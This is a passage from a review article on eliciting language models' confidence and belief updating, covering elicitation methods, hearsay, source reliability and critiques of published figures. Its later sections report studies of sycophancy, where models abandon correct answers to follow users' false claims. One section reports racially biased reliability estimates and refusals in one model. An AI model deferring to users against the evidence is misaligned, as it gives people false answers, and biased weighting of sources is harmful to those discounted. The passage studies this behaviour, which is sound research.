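The real models can't be doing exactly this, since about a quarter or more of their updates went in the wrong direction. But an average over mixed evidence can't rule out something similar. To test for it, an experimenter would have to hold the prior fixed and vary the strength of the evidence in known steps. A model that is generally too cautious would update too little at every step, whereas one that responds only to the direction of the evidence would update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

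## How the elicitation method changes the result

Most of the experiments so far used one way of getting a number out of a model and varied the evidence. Kim and colleagues also varied the method. They ran their question-answering experiment with verbalized confidence, token probability and sampling, and the three sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The clearest case is Gemini-1.5-Flash, which they tested on 200 questions from each dataset. These are its average confidences on the SciQ science questions:

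| Passage in the prompt | Verbalized | Token probability | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.930 | 0.900 | 0.952 |
| Golden | 0.983 | 0.965 | 0.991 |
| Irrelevant | 0.554 | 0.864 | 0.910 |
| Conflicting | 0.771 | 0.907 | 0.955 |

Judging by the first column, Gemini satisfies the disconfirmation condition but badly violates the irrelevance condition. In the other two columns, false passages have almost no effect and irrelevant passages have only a small effect.

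On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, the direction of the change depends on the elicitation method. A falsified solution cut Gemini's verbalized confidence from 0.99 to 0.55, but raised its token probability from 0.83 to 0.91 and its sampling confidence from 0.72 to 0.85. Gemini got no more than 7% of these problems right under any of the three methods.

On TriviaQA, Gemini's average token probability was 0.882 both without a passage and with an irrelevant one, so it appeared to meet the irrelevance condition exactly. But its accuracy fell from 84% to 59%, so the irrelevant text had changed many of its answers. Golden passages raised confidence for both GPT models on every dataset and by every method, but on TriviaQA they lowered Gemini's verbalized confidence from 0.91 to 0.88 while raising its accuracy.

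### A best guess and a probability

Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts. For token probability and sampling, Kim and colleagues asked only for a best guess based on the evidence. For verbalized confidence, they also asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence". A model could read this as asking only how well the passage supports the guess.

Gemini's SciQ results fit that reading. With irrelevant passages, its verbalized confidence fell by 38 points, but its accuracy went from 65% to 66%. It seems to have kept answering from what it had learned in training, but gave a low confidence because the passage didn't support the answer. The 0.55 would then be a reasonable answer to the question in the prompt, but not a posterior. This can't fully explain the effect of irrelevant passages, because on TriviaQA they lowered accuracy as well as verbalized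 confidence.

Asking for a best guess can also keep sampling confidence from tracking credence. Suppose someone is 55% sure that the protein in red blood cells is hemoglobin, and no more than 10% sure of any other answer. Asked for a best guess, they will say "hemoglobin" every time, so their sampling confidence is 1. If a good textbook then raises their credence to 95%, they will still say "hemoglobin" every time, and their sampling confidence will stay at 1. Sampling confidence matches credence only if the model gives each answer with a frequency equal to its credence in that answer. The same is true of token probability, since it is the probability of giving an answer.

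Verbalized confidence and token probability can move in opposite directions on the same evidence. Kim and colleagues tested passages they call coincidental, in which someone reaches the right answer through poor reasoning, such as a trivia night guest who guesses "hemoglobin" because it sounds scientific. On SciQ and TriviaQA, these passages lowered verbalized confidence by 0.01 to 0.12 and raised token probability by 0.05 to 0.21 in all three models. Accuracy rose in every case.

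Kim and colleagues conclude that the models fail to account for how unreliable this evidence is, but the probabilities the models state suggest that they may do so to some extent. A stranger's guess can be enough reason to choose an answer without being enough reason to be confident in it. A model that adopts the guess but gives it a modest probability could therefore be responding sensibly.

### Strong and weak evidence under each method

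Kim and colleagues' second task compares stronger and weaker passages that all contain the correct answer. The stronger passage comes from a reputable source, gives more detail, is more recent or describes a controlled experiment. The weaker one comes from an anonymous or private source, is vaguer, dates from before the 18th century or relies on eyewitnesses. The numbers below are Gemini's average confidence for the stronger passage, then the weaker one.

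| What differs | Verbalized | Token probability | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.981 / 0.822 | 0.944 / 0.955 | 0.974 / 0.986 |
| Detail | 0.976 / 0.944 | 0.947 / 0.942 | 0.978 / 0.981 |
| Date | 0.965 / 0.917 | 0.943 / 0.936 | 0.970 / 0.964 |
| Experiment or eyewitness | 0.974 / 0.933 | 0.942 / 0.955 | 0.973 / 0.982 |

Verbalized confidence was higher with the stronger passage in all four comparisons, while token probability was higher in two and sampling confidence in one. The 16-point difference in verbalized confidence between reputable and anonymous sources is by far the largest gap in the table. Gemini was about one point more confident with the anonymous source when measured by the other two methods.

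For GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o together, the p-values for the difference in confidence are 0.015 for verbal reports, 0.758 for token probability and 0.038 for sampling. The sampling effect appears in the GPT models but not in Gemini. Each p-value pools all four kinds of comparison, so the 0.015 is not evidence about sources in particular.

The best-guess problem probably explains much of this pattern. Every passage contains an answer, and the model can repeat it whoever the source is. Gemini's accuracy in the verbal condition was almost the same with reputable sources (86.5%) as with anonymous ones (85.5%). Token probability and sampling confidence were also already around 0.95, so a stronger source could not raise them much. Finding no effect of source with these two methods would therefore be weak evidence that the model ignores sources. But the effect on verbal confidence could also arise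 if a model had merely learned to write higher numbers near words such as "peer-reviewed".

Higher confidence did not always come with better answers. In the verbal condition, the two GPT models were right more often with the less credible source than the more credible one, and more often with the vaguer passage than the detailed one. Gemini was also right more often with vague passages, by all three methods. By verbal report, it got 87% right with vague passages and 79.5% with detailed ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that extra detail makes the answer harder to pick out. Their scoring may also contribute, because a SciQ answer counts as correct only if it shares enough words with the dataset's answer. A model that takes a more technical term from a detailed passage could be marked wrong.

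### Wording, randomness and the grouping of answers

Token probability can also rise because the evidence uses the same words as the answer, even when the model is no surer that the answer is right. Suppose a model initially gives "heart attack" a probability of 0.45, "myocardial infarction" 0.40 and wrong answers 0.15. It then reads a passage that uses the medical term throughout, and the probabilities become 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. The probability of its top answer has risen from 0.45 to 0.80, but the model is no surer of the diagnosis, because the two correct terms still total 0.85. Golden passages usually contain the answer in the dataset's own wording, so a shift between synonyms may account for some of the rise in token probability after golden evidence.

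*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes a version of the method that avoids this problem and keeps the hypothesis fixed. The prompt is a true-or-false question about a proposition, such as "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", and the model's confidence is the probability it gives to "True". A model may favour "True" whatever the proposition, but this bias cancels out of the comparison if it multiplies the odds by the same factor before and after the evidence.

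Measuring confidence by sampling avoids the wording problem only if the answers are grouped correctly. Suppose ten runs give "carbon dioxide" four times, "CO2" three times, "carbon monoxide" twice and "carbon" once. Confidence in carbon dioxide is 0.4 if only exact matches count, 0.7 if "CO2" is included, and 0.8 if the grouping model also treats "carbon" as careless shorthand for carbon dioxide. If evidence changes how the tested model phrases its answers, the grouping errors can change too, and this can look like an update.

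Experimenters control the randomness in sampling with a setting called the temperature. If the model's own probabilities for a set of one-word answers are $p_1, p_2, \dots$, then at temperature $T$ it gives answer $i$ with probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, sampling returns the top answer 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 91% at 0.5 and 52% at 2. Temperature also changes the apparent size of updates, because it raises the odds between any two answers to the power $1/T$. At a temperature of 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 4 looks like a ratio of 16. An experimenter who sampled at a low temperature could therefore conclude that a model over-updates when its underlying probabilities follow Bayes' theorem. Kim and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

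### Two problems in the published comparison

Kim and colleagues also compare the methods by significance and by calibration error, and in both cases some of their figures look wrong.

For the two GPT models, they report that irrelevant passages lowered confidence when it was measured by verbal report (p = 0.059) or token probability (p = 0.012), but not clearly when it was measured by sampling (p = 0.366). Sampling differs only because GPT-4o's average confidence on TriviaQA rose from 0.845 to 0.943, while the other five averages fell. In the same table, GPT-4o's accuracy without a passage is 0.945 and its calibration error is 0.053. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which here is 0.10, so the confidence, the accuracy or the calibration error must be wrong. If the 0.845 should have been 0.945, all six averages fell, the p-value would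 be about 0.03, and the three methods would agree.

The calibration errors for Gemini's token probabilities are also suspect. In all 29 conditions, the error equals one minus the accuracy, to within 0.005. For example, when 66.5% of answers are right, the error is 0.335. A model that was completely certain of every answer would have this error, but Gemini's average token probability ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. The calculation probably treated every confidence as 1. These errors add no information beyond the accuracy, so they are not evidence that token probability is badly calibrated.

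### One estimate or five

The methods compared so far produce different kinds of numbers. Jhang used written probabilities for a fixed statement throughout and varied only how many the model had to write. In the first version, the model gives one probability. In the second, it gives five estimates and a weight for how likely each one is, and the experimenter takes the weighted average.

One reason to try this is to get fewer answers near 0% and 100%, which leave little room for further movement. The table shows how often seven of the 15 configurations gave extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) and how far their answers moved, on average, in the labelled direction.

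| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Difference with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | −7.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | −13.7 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | −2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | −2.3 |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | +0.5 |
| gemini-3.8-flash, low effort | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | −2.5 |
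| gemini-3.8-flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | −3.7 |

Extreme answers became rarer in all 15 configurations. The loss of movement varied far more. OLMo-2-7B lost more than two thirds of its movement, and Qwen2.5-7B, which is not in the table, also lost 13.7 points. In an exploratory run on a small set of items, Llama-3.1-8B lost 22.9 of about 24 points. Gemma-4-31B lost 2.9 points, and for claude-sonnet-5.5 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

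A researcher using OLMo-2-7B could therefore report an average movement of 20 points or of 6, depending only on the form of the question. The smaller figure isn't necessarily worse, since nobody knows how far these probabilities should move. Fewer extreme answers aren't necessarily better either, because some statements are almost certainly false once the new sentence is added. Jhang also points out that without cases where the probability should stay the same, we can't tell whether five estimates make a model more discriminating or just less responsive to all evidence.

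### How averaging shrinks an update

Averaging can produce both effects at once. Suppose a model gives its main estimate $m$ a weight of $w$, and divides the remaining weight among other estimates whose average is $f$. The reported figure is

$$M = wm + (1-w)f.$$

If the evidence changes the main estimate but not the others, the reported figure $M$ changes by only $w$ times as much, where $w$ is the main estimate's weight. With $w = 0.4$, a fall in the main estimate from 80% to 30% lowers $M$ by 20 points instead of 50. Extreme answers disappear for the same reason. If the main estimate is 100% with a weight of 0.6 and the others average 50%, $M$ is 80%.

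One of Jhang's items, about an older woman using a computer, shows how much can depend on the elicitation method. The weakening sentence places her at a counter in an Apple store. After reading it, claude-sonnet-5.5 gave estimates of 15%, 20%, 12%, 25% and 8%, with a weighted average of 17%. A 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 also gave 15%, with its largest weight, 0.40. But it gave 35% a weight of 0.30 and 55% a weight of 0.15, which Jhang connects with the possibility that the woman has brought in her own laptop for repair.

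The direction of Gemma's update on this item depends on how one summarizes its five estimates. Its highest-weighted estimate fell from 75% to 15%, and its weighted average fell from 49.6% to 32.5%. But its unweighted average rose from 20% to 37%, so by that measure the weakening sentence raised Gemma's confidence in the statement.

If averaging alone explained the lost movement, the top-weighted estimate should move about as far as a single answer. This holds for gpt-oss-120b, where the top-weighted estimate moves 1.7 points further than the single answer, while the weighted average moves 2.3 points less and the unweighted average 5.9 points less. For Qwen3-8B, the top-weighted estimate recovers some of the lost movement. For OLMo-2-7B, it recovers none and moves 14.5 points less than the single answer. In that model, the estimates themselves stopped following the evidence. OLMo-2-7B also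 often failed to follow the format, and fewer than 30% of its responses had weights that added up to roughly 1.

There is a good reason to prefer the weighted average to the top-weighted estimate, even though the top-weighted estimate moves most in these results. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 90% or a 50% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.70 in heads. Similarly, if the five estimates are guesses about a chance and the weights reflect how likely the model thinks each guess is, the weighted average is the model's credence and should match the single answer it gives when asked directly. In a small follow-up with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, however, the weighted average was almost nine points lower than the single answer in both models, averaged over the same 150 prompts.

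### Small updates hidden by rounding

An average of five estimates can take many more values than a single rounded estimate, so it should show any small updates that rounding had hidden.

In gpt-6.1-sol, more finely graded answers seem to reveal correct updates that rounding had hidden. The share of sentences that produced no movement fell from 8% to 3%, the share that moved the model the right way rose from 83% to 87%, and the share that moved it the wrong way stayed near 9%. In OLMo-2-7B, the share that produced no movement fell from 29% to 1%, but the share that moved the model the right way rose only from 55% to 59%, while the share that moved it the wrong way rose from 16% to 40%. In Qwen3-8B, the share of right-way movements did not rise and the share of wrong-way movements doubled. There is therefore little sign that rounding had hidden correct updates in the two small models, where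 the finer grading mostly exposed noise.

Jhang's repeat runs of OLMo-2-7B support this. The average difference between two answers to the same question rose from 7.7 points with a single estimate to 9.5 with five, while the amount the evidence moved the answers fell by two thirds.

### The effect of the answer format

The follow-up with gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-mini tested smaller changes to the prompt on 30 pairs of scenes and statements, keeping the evidence the same. When asked for a single estimate, gpt-4o-mini moved an average of 21.6 points in the labelled direction. It moved 13.2 points when asked for five weighted estimates and 18.7 when asked for five without weights. When it had to give the weighted estimates in JSON, a data format with no room for prose, it moved 6.7 points.

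A model can update less and still distinguish just as well between kinds of evidence. Jhang also measured how often a randomly chosen strengthening sentence raised the probability more than a randomly chosen weakening sentence did, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shrinking every update by the same factor leaves this score unchanged.

For gpt-4.1-mini, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced average movement from 20.5 points to 12.0, but the score stayed at 0.863. The updates were smaller but distinguished strengthening sentences from weakening ones equally well. For gpt-4o-mini, the score fell from 0.906 to 0.855, so its updates distinguished them less well. Both models scored highest, at about 0.92, when they wrote a few sentences of reasoning before giving a single estimate. This score is a fairer basis for comparing methods than average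 movement, though it doesn't measure whether updates are the right size.

### Whether any of these numbers is a credence

Even if all the methods gave the same number, it might not be a degree of belief. On the usual philosophical account, a degree of belief, or credence, is a mental state that, together with a person's desires, helps cause what they do. A rival account treats it as a formal quantity derived from a pattern of choices. A number that a model writes after the word "Probability" is not obviously either of these.

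Keeling and Street argue that researchers who speak of a model's confidence generally mean it literally. They say the term is not just shorthand for the probability of the next token, because researchers also attribute to models confidence in claims about the world. They also argue that researchers mean more than a useful figure extracted from a model, with no suggestion that it reflects an inner state. Many of these researchers want honest models, and honesty requires a model's stated confidence to match its actual confidence. Some of the researchers point out that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person.

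Claims that a language model has a particular credence can be false if they are meant literally. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have them, existing methods may not detect them, in which case most of the credences that researchers attribute to models would be wrong.

One reply is that a test of updating doesn't require the model to have credences. Confirmation, disconfirmation and irrelevance can be defined as relations between probabilities, and we can check whether a model's numbers satisfy them without settling what those numbers represent. A weather service's stated probability of rain should fall when the evidence points to dry weather, even if its software doesn't believe anything. People who rely on a chatbot's stated probabilities likewise have reason to want them to be consistent.

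This reply works for numbers offered as the probability of a definite statement, so it defends Jhang's test fairly well. It works less well for token probability and sampling when the prompt asks for a best guess. The frequency with which a model gives an answer was never offered as the probability that the answer is true, so the model is hardly inconsistent if it doesn't treat it as one. The reply also doesn't support Kim and colleagues' suggestion that, from a Bayesian point of view, language models lack justified belief, because that suggestion depends on the numbers measuring belief.

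Disagreement between methods might be evidence against credences, since a single inner state should affect the results of all of them. Gemini's results are weak evidence of this kind, because the prompts asked for different things. A fairer test would put the same statement in every prompt and measure the model's probability of answering "True", the share of "True" answers over many runs and the probability the model writes when asked for one, each before and after the same evidence. If the model answers in one word at a temperature of 1, the first two figures should agree whether or not it has credences, because the share of "True" answers is an estimate of the probability of "True". Only a comparison with the written probability would therefore be informative.

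## Experiments that change the source of a claim

Experimenters test whether language models give more weight to better sources by keeping a claim fixed and changing the description of its source. Some only reword a fact as hearsay. Others name a source, such as an encyclopedia or an anonymous Reddit post, and leave the model to judge how reliable it is. A few state how often the source is right, such as 90% of the time. Only experiments that state this make it possible to calculate how much the model should change its confidence, and the calculation also requires the number of possible answers and the model's initial confidence.

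### Facts and hearsay

Jhang's everyday scenes, in which an extra sentence makes a statement more or less likely, came in two versions. One introduced the sentence with "Here is something else you learned", and the other, the hearsay version, with "Someone said that". When models gave a single estimate, the hearsay version reduced average movement in the labelled direction by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. It reduced movement by 0.9 points for gpt-oss-120b and increased it by 0.6 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

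Bayes' theorem requires some reduction. Let the new fact have probability $a$ if the hypothesis is true and $b$ if it is false. Let the speaker assert the fact with probability $t$ when it is true and $f$ when it is not. If the speaker's words depend on the hypothesis only through the fact, the likelihood ratio of the report is

$$\frac{at + (1-a)f}{bt + (1-b)f}.$$

This ratio lies between 1 and $a/b$, the ratio for the fact itself, as long as $t$ is greater than $f$. In the library example, lit windows have a ratio of 4 and raise the probability that the library is open from 0.30 to 0.63. If a passer-by says the lights are on, and passers-by say this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 2.85 and the probability rises to 0.55. The ratio also can't exceed $t/f$, which is 9 here, however decisive the fact would have been. Hearsay should therefore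 weaken strong evidence more than it weakens weak evidence.

The table shows how many points of movement hearsay removed in seven of the configurations, calculated from the averages that Jhang reports.

| Model | Lost after strengthening sentences | Lost after weakening sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.7 | −0.1 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.7 | 0.1 |
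| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| gemini-3.8-flash, low effort | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| gemini-3.8-flash, high effort | 3.0 | 5.2 |

In five of the seven models, most of the loss came after weakening sentences. The ceiling on hearsay could explain this if weakening sentences are the more decisive ones. It can't explain the result for OLMo-2-7B, whose answers moved most after weakening sentences but showed no loss after them.

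In all seven of these configurations, which Jhang ran locally or through command-line tools, hearsay also produced more movements in the wrong direction. The share of such movements rose from 14.6% to 17.3% for Qwen3-8B, from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2-7B and from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol. Jhang concludes that hearsay shifts the direction of movement as well as discounting it. A discount alone can't reverse an update in the formula above, but random variation between runs makes this conclusion less secure. Suppose a sentence should raise an answer by 10 points and the measured change has a standard deviation of 10. The measured change will be negative 16% of the time. If hearsay cuts the true effect to 7 points, that rises to 24%, although the true effect is still positive. The answers of gpt-6.1-sol vary less between runs, but its increase is only about six sentences out of 240.

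"Someone" may be an eyewitness or a stranger who is guessing, so a model could be right to discount the report by two points or by nine. This experiment therefore shows that most models distinguish a report from a fact, but it doesn't test how they respond to reliability. Turkish offers another way to vary hearsay, because its verbs can carry a suffix that marks how the speaker came to know something. Jhang, Karakaş and Şimşek found in 2026 that, in a task using these suffixes, the credibility of the source had a stable effect on people but an unstable and often reversed effect on language models.

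### An encyclopedia and an anonymous post

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that a model could answer correctly and put a false answer in the prompt. They attributed the false answer to the Encyclopedia Britannica, to an anonymous Reddit post or to no source. One prompt cites Britannica for the claim that Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, which Nissan made.

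Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured the effect inside the model. As a model writes out its reasoning, it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, at every layer for every word. They copied these states one at a time into a separate run of the same model and checked whether the resulting text contained the right answer or the false one. Their score is the share of states that yielded the right answer minus the share that yielded the false one, so it is positive when the right answer appears more often. The table gives the median scores.

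| Text before the question | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False answer from the Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models responded to the label in the right direction, but the claim mattered much more than the label. Mentioning the false answer lowers the score a little even when the sentence is neutral, as in "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, so the neutral sentence is the fairest baseline. Measured from that baseline, the Reddit post moved each model about 76% as far as Britannica did. A claim with no source had nearly the same effect as one from Britannica. The models seem to have taken an unattributed claim almost at face value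 and discounted it slightly when it was labeled "Reddit".

These scores are not probabilities, so no formula gives the correct gap between the two labels. A state might also yield "Fiat" because the model is explaining why Fiat is wrong. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tried to allow for this by averaging over all of the reasoning. The states affect the final answer to some extent. When the researchers strengthened one answer's representation inside the model, the final scores shifted towards that answer in 67% to 85% of factual questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

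### Preference and repetition

Another design puts two conflicting documents in the prompt and tests which one the model follows. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues (2026) used invented sources so that a model could not rely on what it had learned about a particular newspaper or website. The 13 open-weight models they tested preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Similarly, in a 2026 experiment that Jhang cites, Bajaj and Tiganj found that models defer more readily to an earlier answer when it is labeled "human expert".

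When Schuster and colleagues repeated the claim from the less credible source, the models' preference reversed. This can be correct if the repetitions are independent reports, but it is a mistake if they all come from one source. On a yes/no question, one source that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9. Six independent sources that are each right 60% of the time have a combined ratio of 1.5⁶, or 11.4, so a model should favor their claim. If one such source repeats itself six times, or five websites copy a sixth, the ratio stays at 1.5 and the model should favor the more reliable source. Schuster and colleagues propose a method that cuts the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and keeps at least 72.5% of the models' original preferences. Cutting the effect this way would make a model worse at weighing independent reports.

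*Formality is Favored* (2024), an earlier paper, hypothesizes that such preferences arise because a model learns during training which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of its data. Newspapers and scientific reports agree with other texts more often, so the model would learn their version when texts conflict. To test this, the experimenters trained models on texts with artificial source and date labels and varied how often the texts under each label agreed with the others. Agreement is a reasonable guide to accuracy when texts have independent origins, but websites that copy one another also agree, and a model that learned in this way could come to trust them.

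### Reliable sites and popular ones

Real websites differ in both reliability and popularity, and a model may confuse the two. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) separates them by using 132 news sites, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two of reliability. The reliability scores come from a composite of existing ratings of web domains.

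Ashkinaze and colleagues test whether models update more when a claim comes from a more reliable site. In each trial, a model first answers a numerical question, such as how many pupils there were per teacher in Angola in 1984. It then reads that a site gives a certain figure, which the experimenters made by multiplying the true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Finally, it answers again. If the model says 30, reads 80 and then says 50, its update is 20. The experimenters compare sites on the same question with the same multiplier, so differences in units between questions don't affect the comparison.

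Thirteen models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, performed near chance over nearly 670,000 trials. They relied on a site's popularity roughly twice as much as on its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at updating towards true claims, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

The score needs careful interpretation, because even a good reasoner would not always react differently to two sites. The source should visibly affect the answer mainly when the model is moderately confident in its own figure. A model that is nearly certain should ignore a claim three times as large from either site, and one that has no idea may reasonably adopt the figure from either. A site's rating for news reporting is also weak evidence of how well it handles Angolan school statistics from 1984. And the model may never have learned whether an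 obscure site is reliable. Caution towards unfamiliar names is then sensible, but it will look like a preference for popularity.

Lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. Models used sources better when the prompt told them to rate the site's reliability before answering again, so they had some relevant knowledge that they did not apply unprompted.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked 299 American users of language models whether they endorsed the principles behind the scores, and most did. One principle is that a model whose first answer is correct should not change it when it sees a conflicting claim. But a model can be correct and unsure, in which case it should update toward a reliable source that disagrees. Applied strictly, the principle penalizes a model for responding to sources in a way that another principle rewards.

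### Signs of credibility that carry no information

Descriptions of a source can also influence a model when they give no reason for trust. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models weighed a claim from one source alongside claims from others. Adding a valid description of the source's method, with statistics, turned it from the least influential source into the dominant one. Mathematically impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Nearly all the models could spot an impossible confidence interval when they examined the claim by itself, but they largely lost that ability when the prompt contained four sources.

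Race is another such feature. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a source had a true reliability of 0.80. One model configuration, Luna High, estimated its reliability at 0.78 on average when the prompt described the source as white and 0.69 when it described the source as Black. On a yes/no question with a prior of 0.30, a "yes" from the white source would raise the probability to 0.60 and a "yes" from the Black source would raise it to 0.49, so only the first would make "yes" the more likely answer. Some of this bias appears in refusals to assess a source. The model declined to assess a Black male professor 27% of the time and a white male professor 10% of the time, even though its average reliability estimate was 0.77 for both.

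A model could therefore score well on a comparison between an encyclopedia and an anonymous post by responding to formal language, technical detail or social status. Kim and colleagues' comparison of reputable and anonymous sources has the same weakness because the wording of the passages changed with the source.

### A stated record of accuracy

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) stated a source's accuracy in the prompt and changed only the number. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that mostly have ten options. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly and added a sentence in which an independent source endorsed one wrong option. They gave the source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, and used three wordings, such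 as "has a 90% accuracy rate", to reduce the influence of any one phrase.

The models chose the wrong option given by the source more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. This is the most direct evidence that language models respond to reliability itself, because the claim, the question and the type of source stayed the same. It does not show whether they respond by the right amount.

The right amount depends on the number of options, as in the four-option example in the first section. With ten options, a source that is right with probability $r$, and whose errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options, names any particular wrong one with probability $(1-r)/9$. Its report therefore favours the named option over any other by a ratio of

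$$\frac{9r}{1-r}.$$

This ratio equals 1 when $r$ is 10%, the accuracy of a blind guess. A source that is right half the time favours its answer by 9 to 1, and one that is right 20% of the time still provides weak evidence for its answer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90, the option that the source will endorse 0.05, and the other eight options 0.05 between them. After the report, it should hold these credences:

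| Source is right | Ratio in favour of the endorsed option | Credence in the right answer | Credence in the endorsed option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 20% of the time | 2.25 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 50% of the time | 9 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 90% of the time | 81 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 95% of the time | 171 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

This model should switch to the wrong option when the source is right 90% or 95% of the time, but not when it is right 50% of the time. The two options are equally likely when the source's accuracy is two thirds. Following the 90% source is the correct response to the information in the prompt, even though the resulting answer is false. With the 50% source, the model should keep its answer but become much less confident in it. Shapira and colleagues asked only for the letter of an option, so a model that lost confidence but kept its answer would appear to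 have ignored the source.

The stated accuracy at which a model should switch to the source's answer depends on the model's prior. It should follow a source described as 20% accurate only if it initially found the right answer less than 2.25 times as probable as the endorsed one. For a 50% source the limit is 9 times, and for a 90% source it is 81 times. A model that begins with 0.99 on the right answer and 0.002 on the endorsed one, a ratio of 495, should resist even the 90% source. Over many questions, the share on which a perfect Bayesian follows the source would rise smoothly with stated accuracy. Good updating would therefore produce a rising share, but so would any habit of trusting larger numbers more. Without the model's prior on each question, we can't tell whether it follows the source too often.

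The assumption of evenly spread errors is also doubtful. Shapira and colleagues chose the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, found most plausible, and a fallible source is likely to find it plausible too. If half of the source's errors fall on that option, the source gives the right answer only $2r/(1-r)$ times as often as it. For a 90% source this is 18 times. The model in the table started with a probability of 0.90 for the right answer and 0.05 for the wrong option, so it should assign them equal probability after the source names the wrong one. A model that took account of the option's plausibility would follow the source less often than the simple formula implies.

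### Users and other sources

Shapira and colleagues see deference to users as part of the same tendency. The models they tested followed a false claim more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or several agreeing sources than when it came from the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often. They also swapped the two options and the order of the two statements, so neither the options nor the order can explain this result.

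The user had more influence than an unnamed third party, such as a friend who had looked at the question. This agrees with Atwell and colleagues' finding that most models shift further towards a user's opinion than towards a stranger's. One possible reason is a learned tendency to please the user. To test this, Shapira and colleagues stated in some prompts that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both. The models could also answer questions about who would see the reply, so they had not missed that information. This is evidence against the idea that models agree to win the user's approval for a particular answer, but training on users' approval could still have taught them to agree with users regardless of who sees the answer.

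Models that defer less to users also tend to defer less to credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted a claim in 21% of cases when it came from the user and in 27% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. In half of these cases the model had answered the question correctly and the claim supported a wrong option, and in the other half it had answered incorrectly and the claim supported the correct option.

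The combined figures don't show the two most important rates, how often each model abandoned a correct answer and how often it accepted a correction, but they set limits on both. Sonnet 5 followed the credible source in 98% of all cases, so it must have abandoned its correct answers at least about 96% of the time. Opus 5 followed it in 27%, so it accepted a correction on at most about 54% of the questions it had got wrong. Sonnet's figure is hard to defend unless its own answers were quite uncertain or the sources were nearly infallible. Opus's resistance looks excessive, though some of it may be justified, because when a strong model's answer is marked wrong, the answer key is sometimes at fault.

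Opus 5 accepted claims from a credible source only six points more often than a user's unsupported opinion, while Sonnet 5 had a gap of 20 points. Opus ranks much better than Sonnet on deference to users alone, but its low figure reflects a general reluctance to change its answers more than good judgement about sources. When the experimenters told models in the prompt not to defer to users, or altered their internal states to make them defer less, the models also accepted reliable sources less often. The correlation between the drop in deference to users and the drop in acceptance of reliable sources was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for two small open-weight models.

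Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in the small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. On new questions in the original wording, Llama then gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and its performance on unrelated tests hardly changed. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. Removing the targeted weights also made both models respond less to reliable sources, including when those sources were right.

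These results show overlap, but the weights might partly support something simpler than updating, which is repeating an option that the prompt endorses. Removing the weights cut Llama's movement in log odds by 40% to 53% when a reliable source named an answer, but by 13% to 15% when the source only doubted Llama's current answer and named no alternative. This suggests that the weights mostly affect how Llama responds to named options. In Qwen, the cut was at least as large for doubts as for named answers, so repetition can't be the full explanation there.

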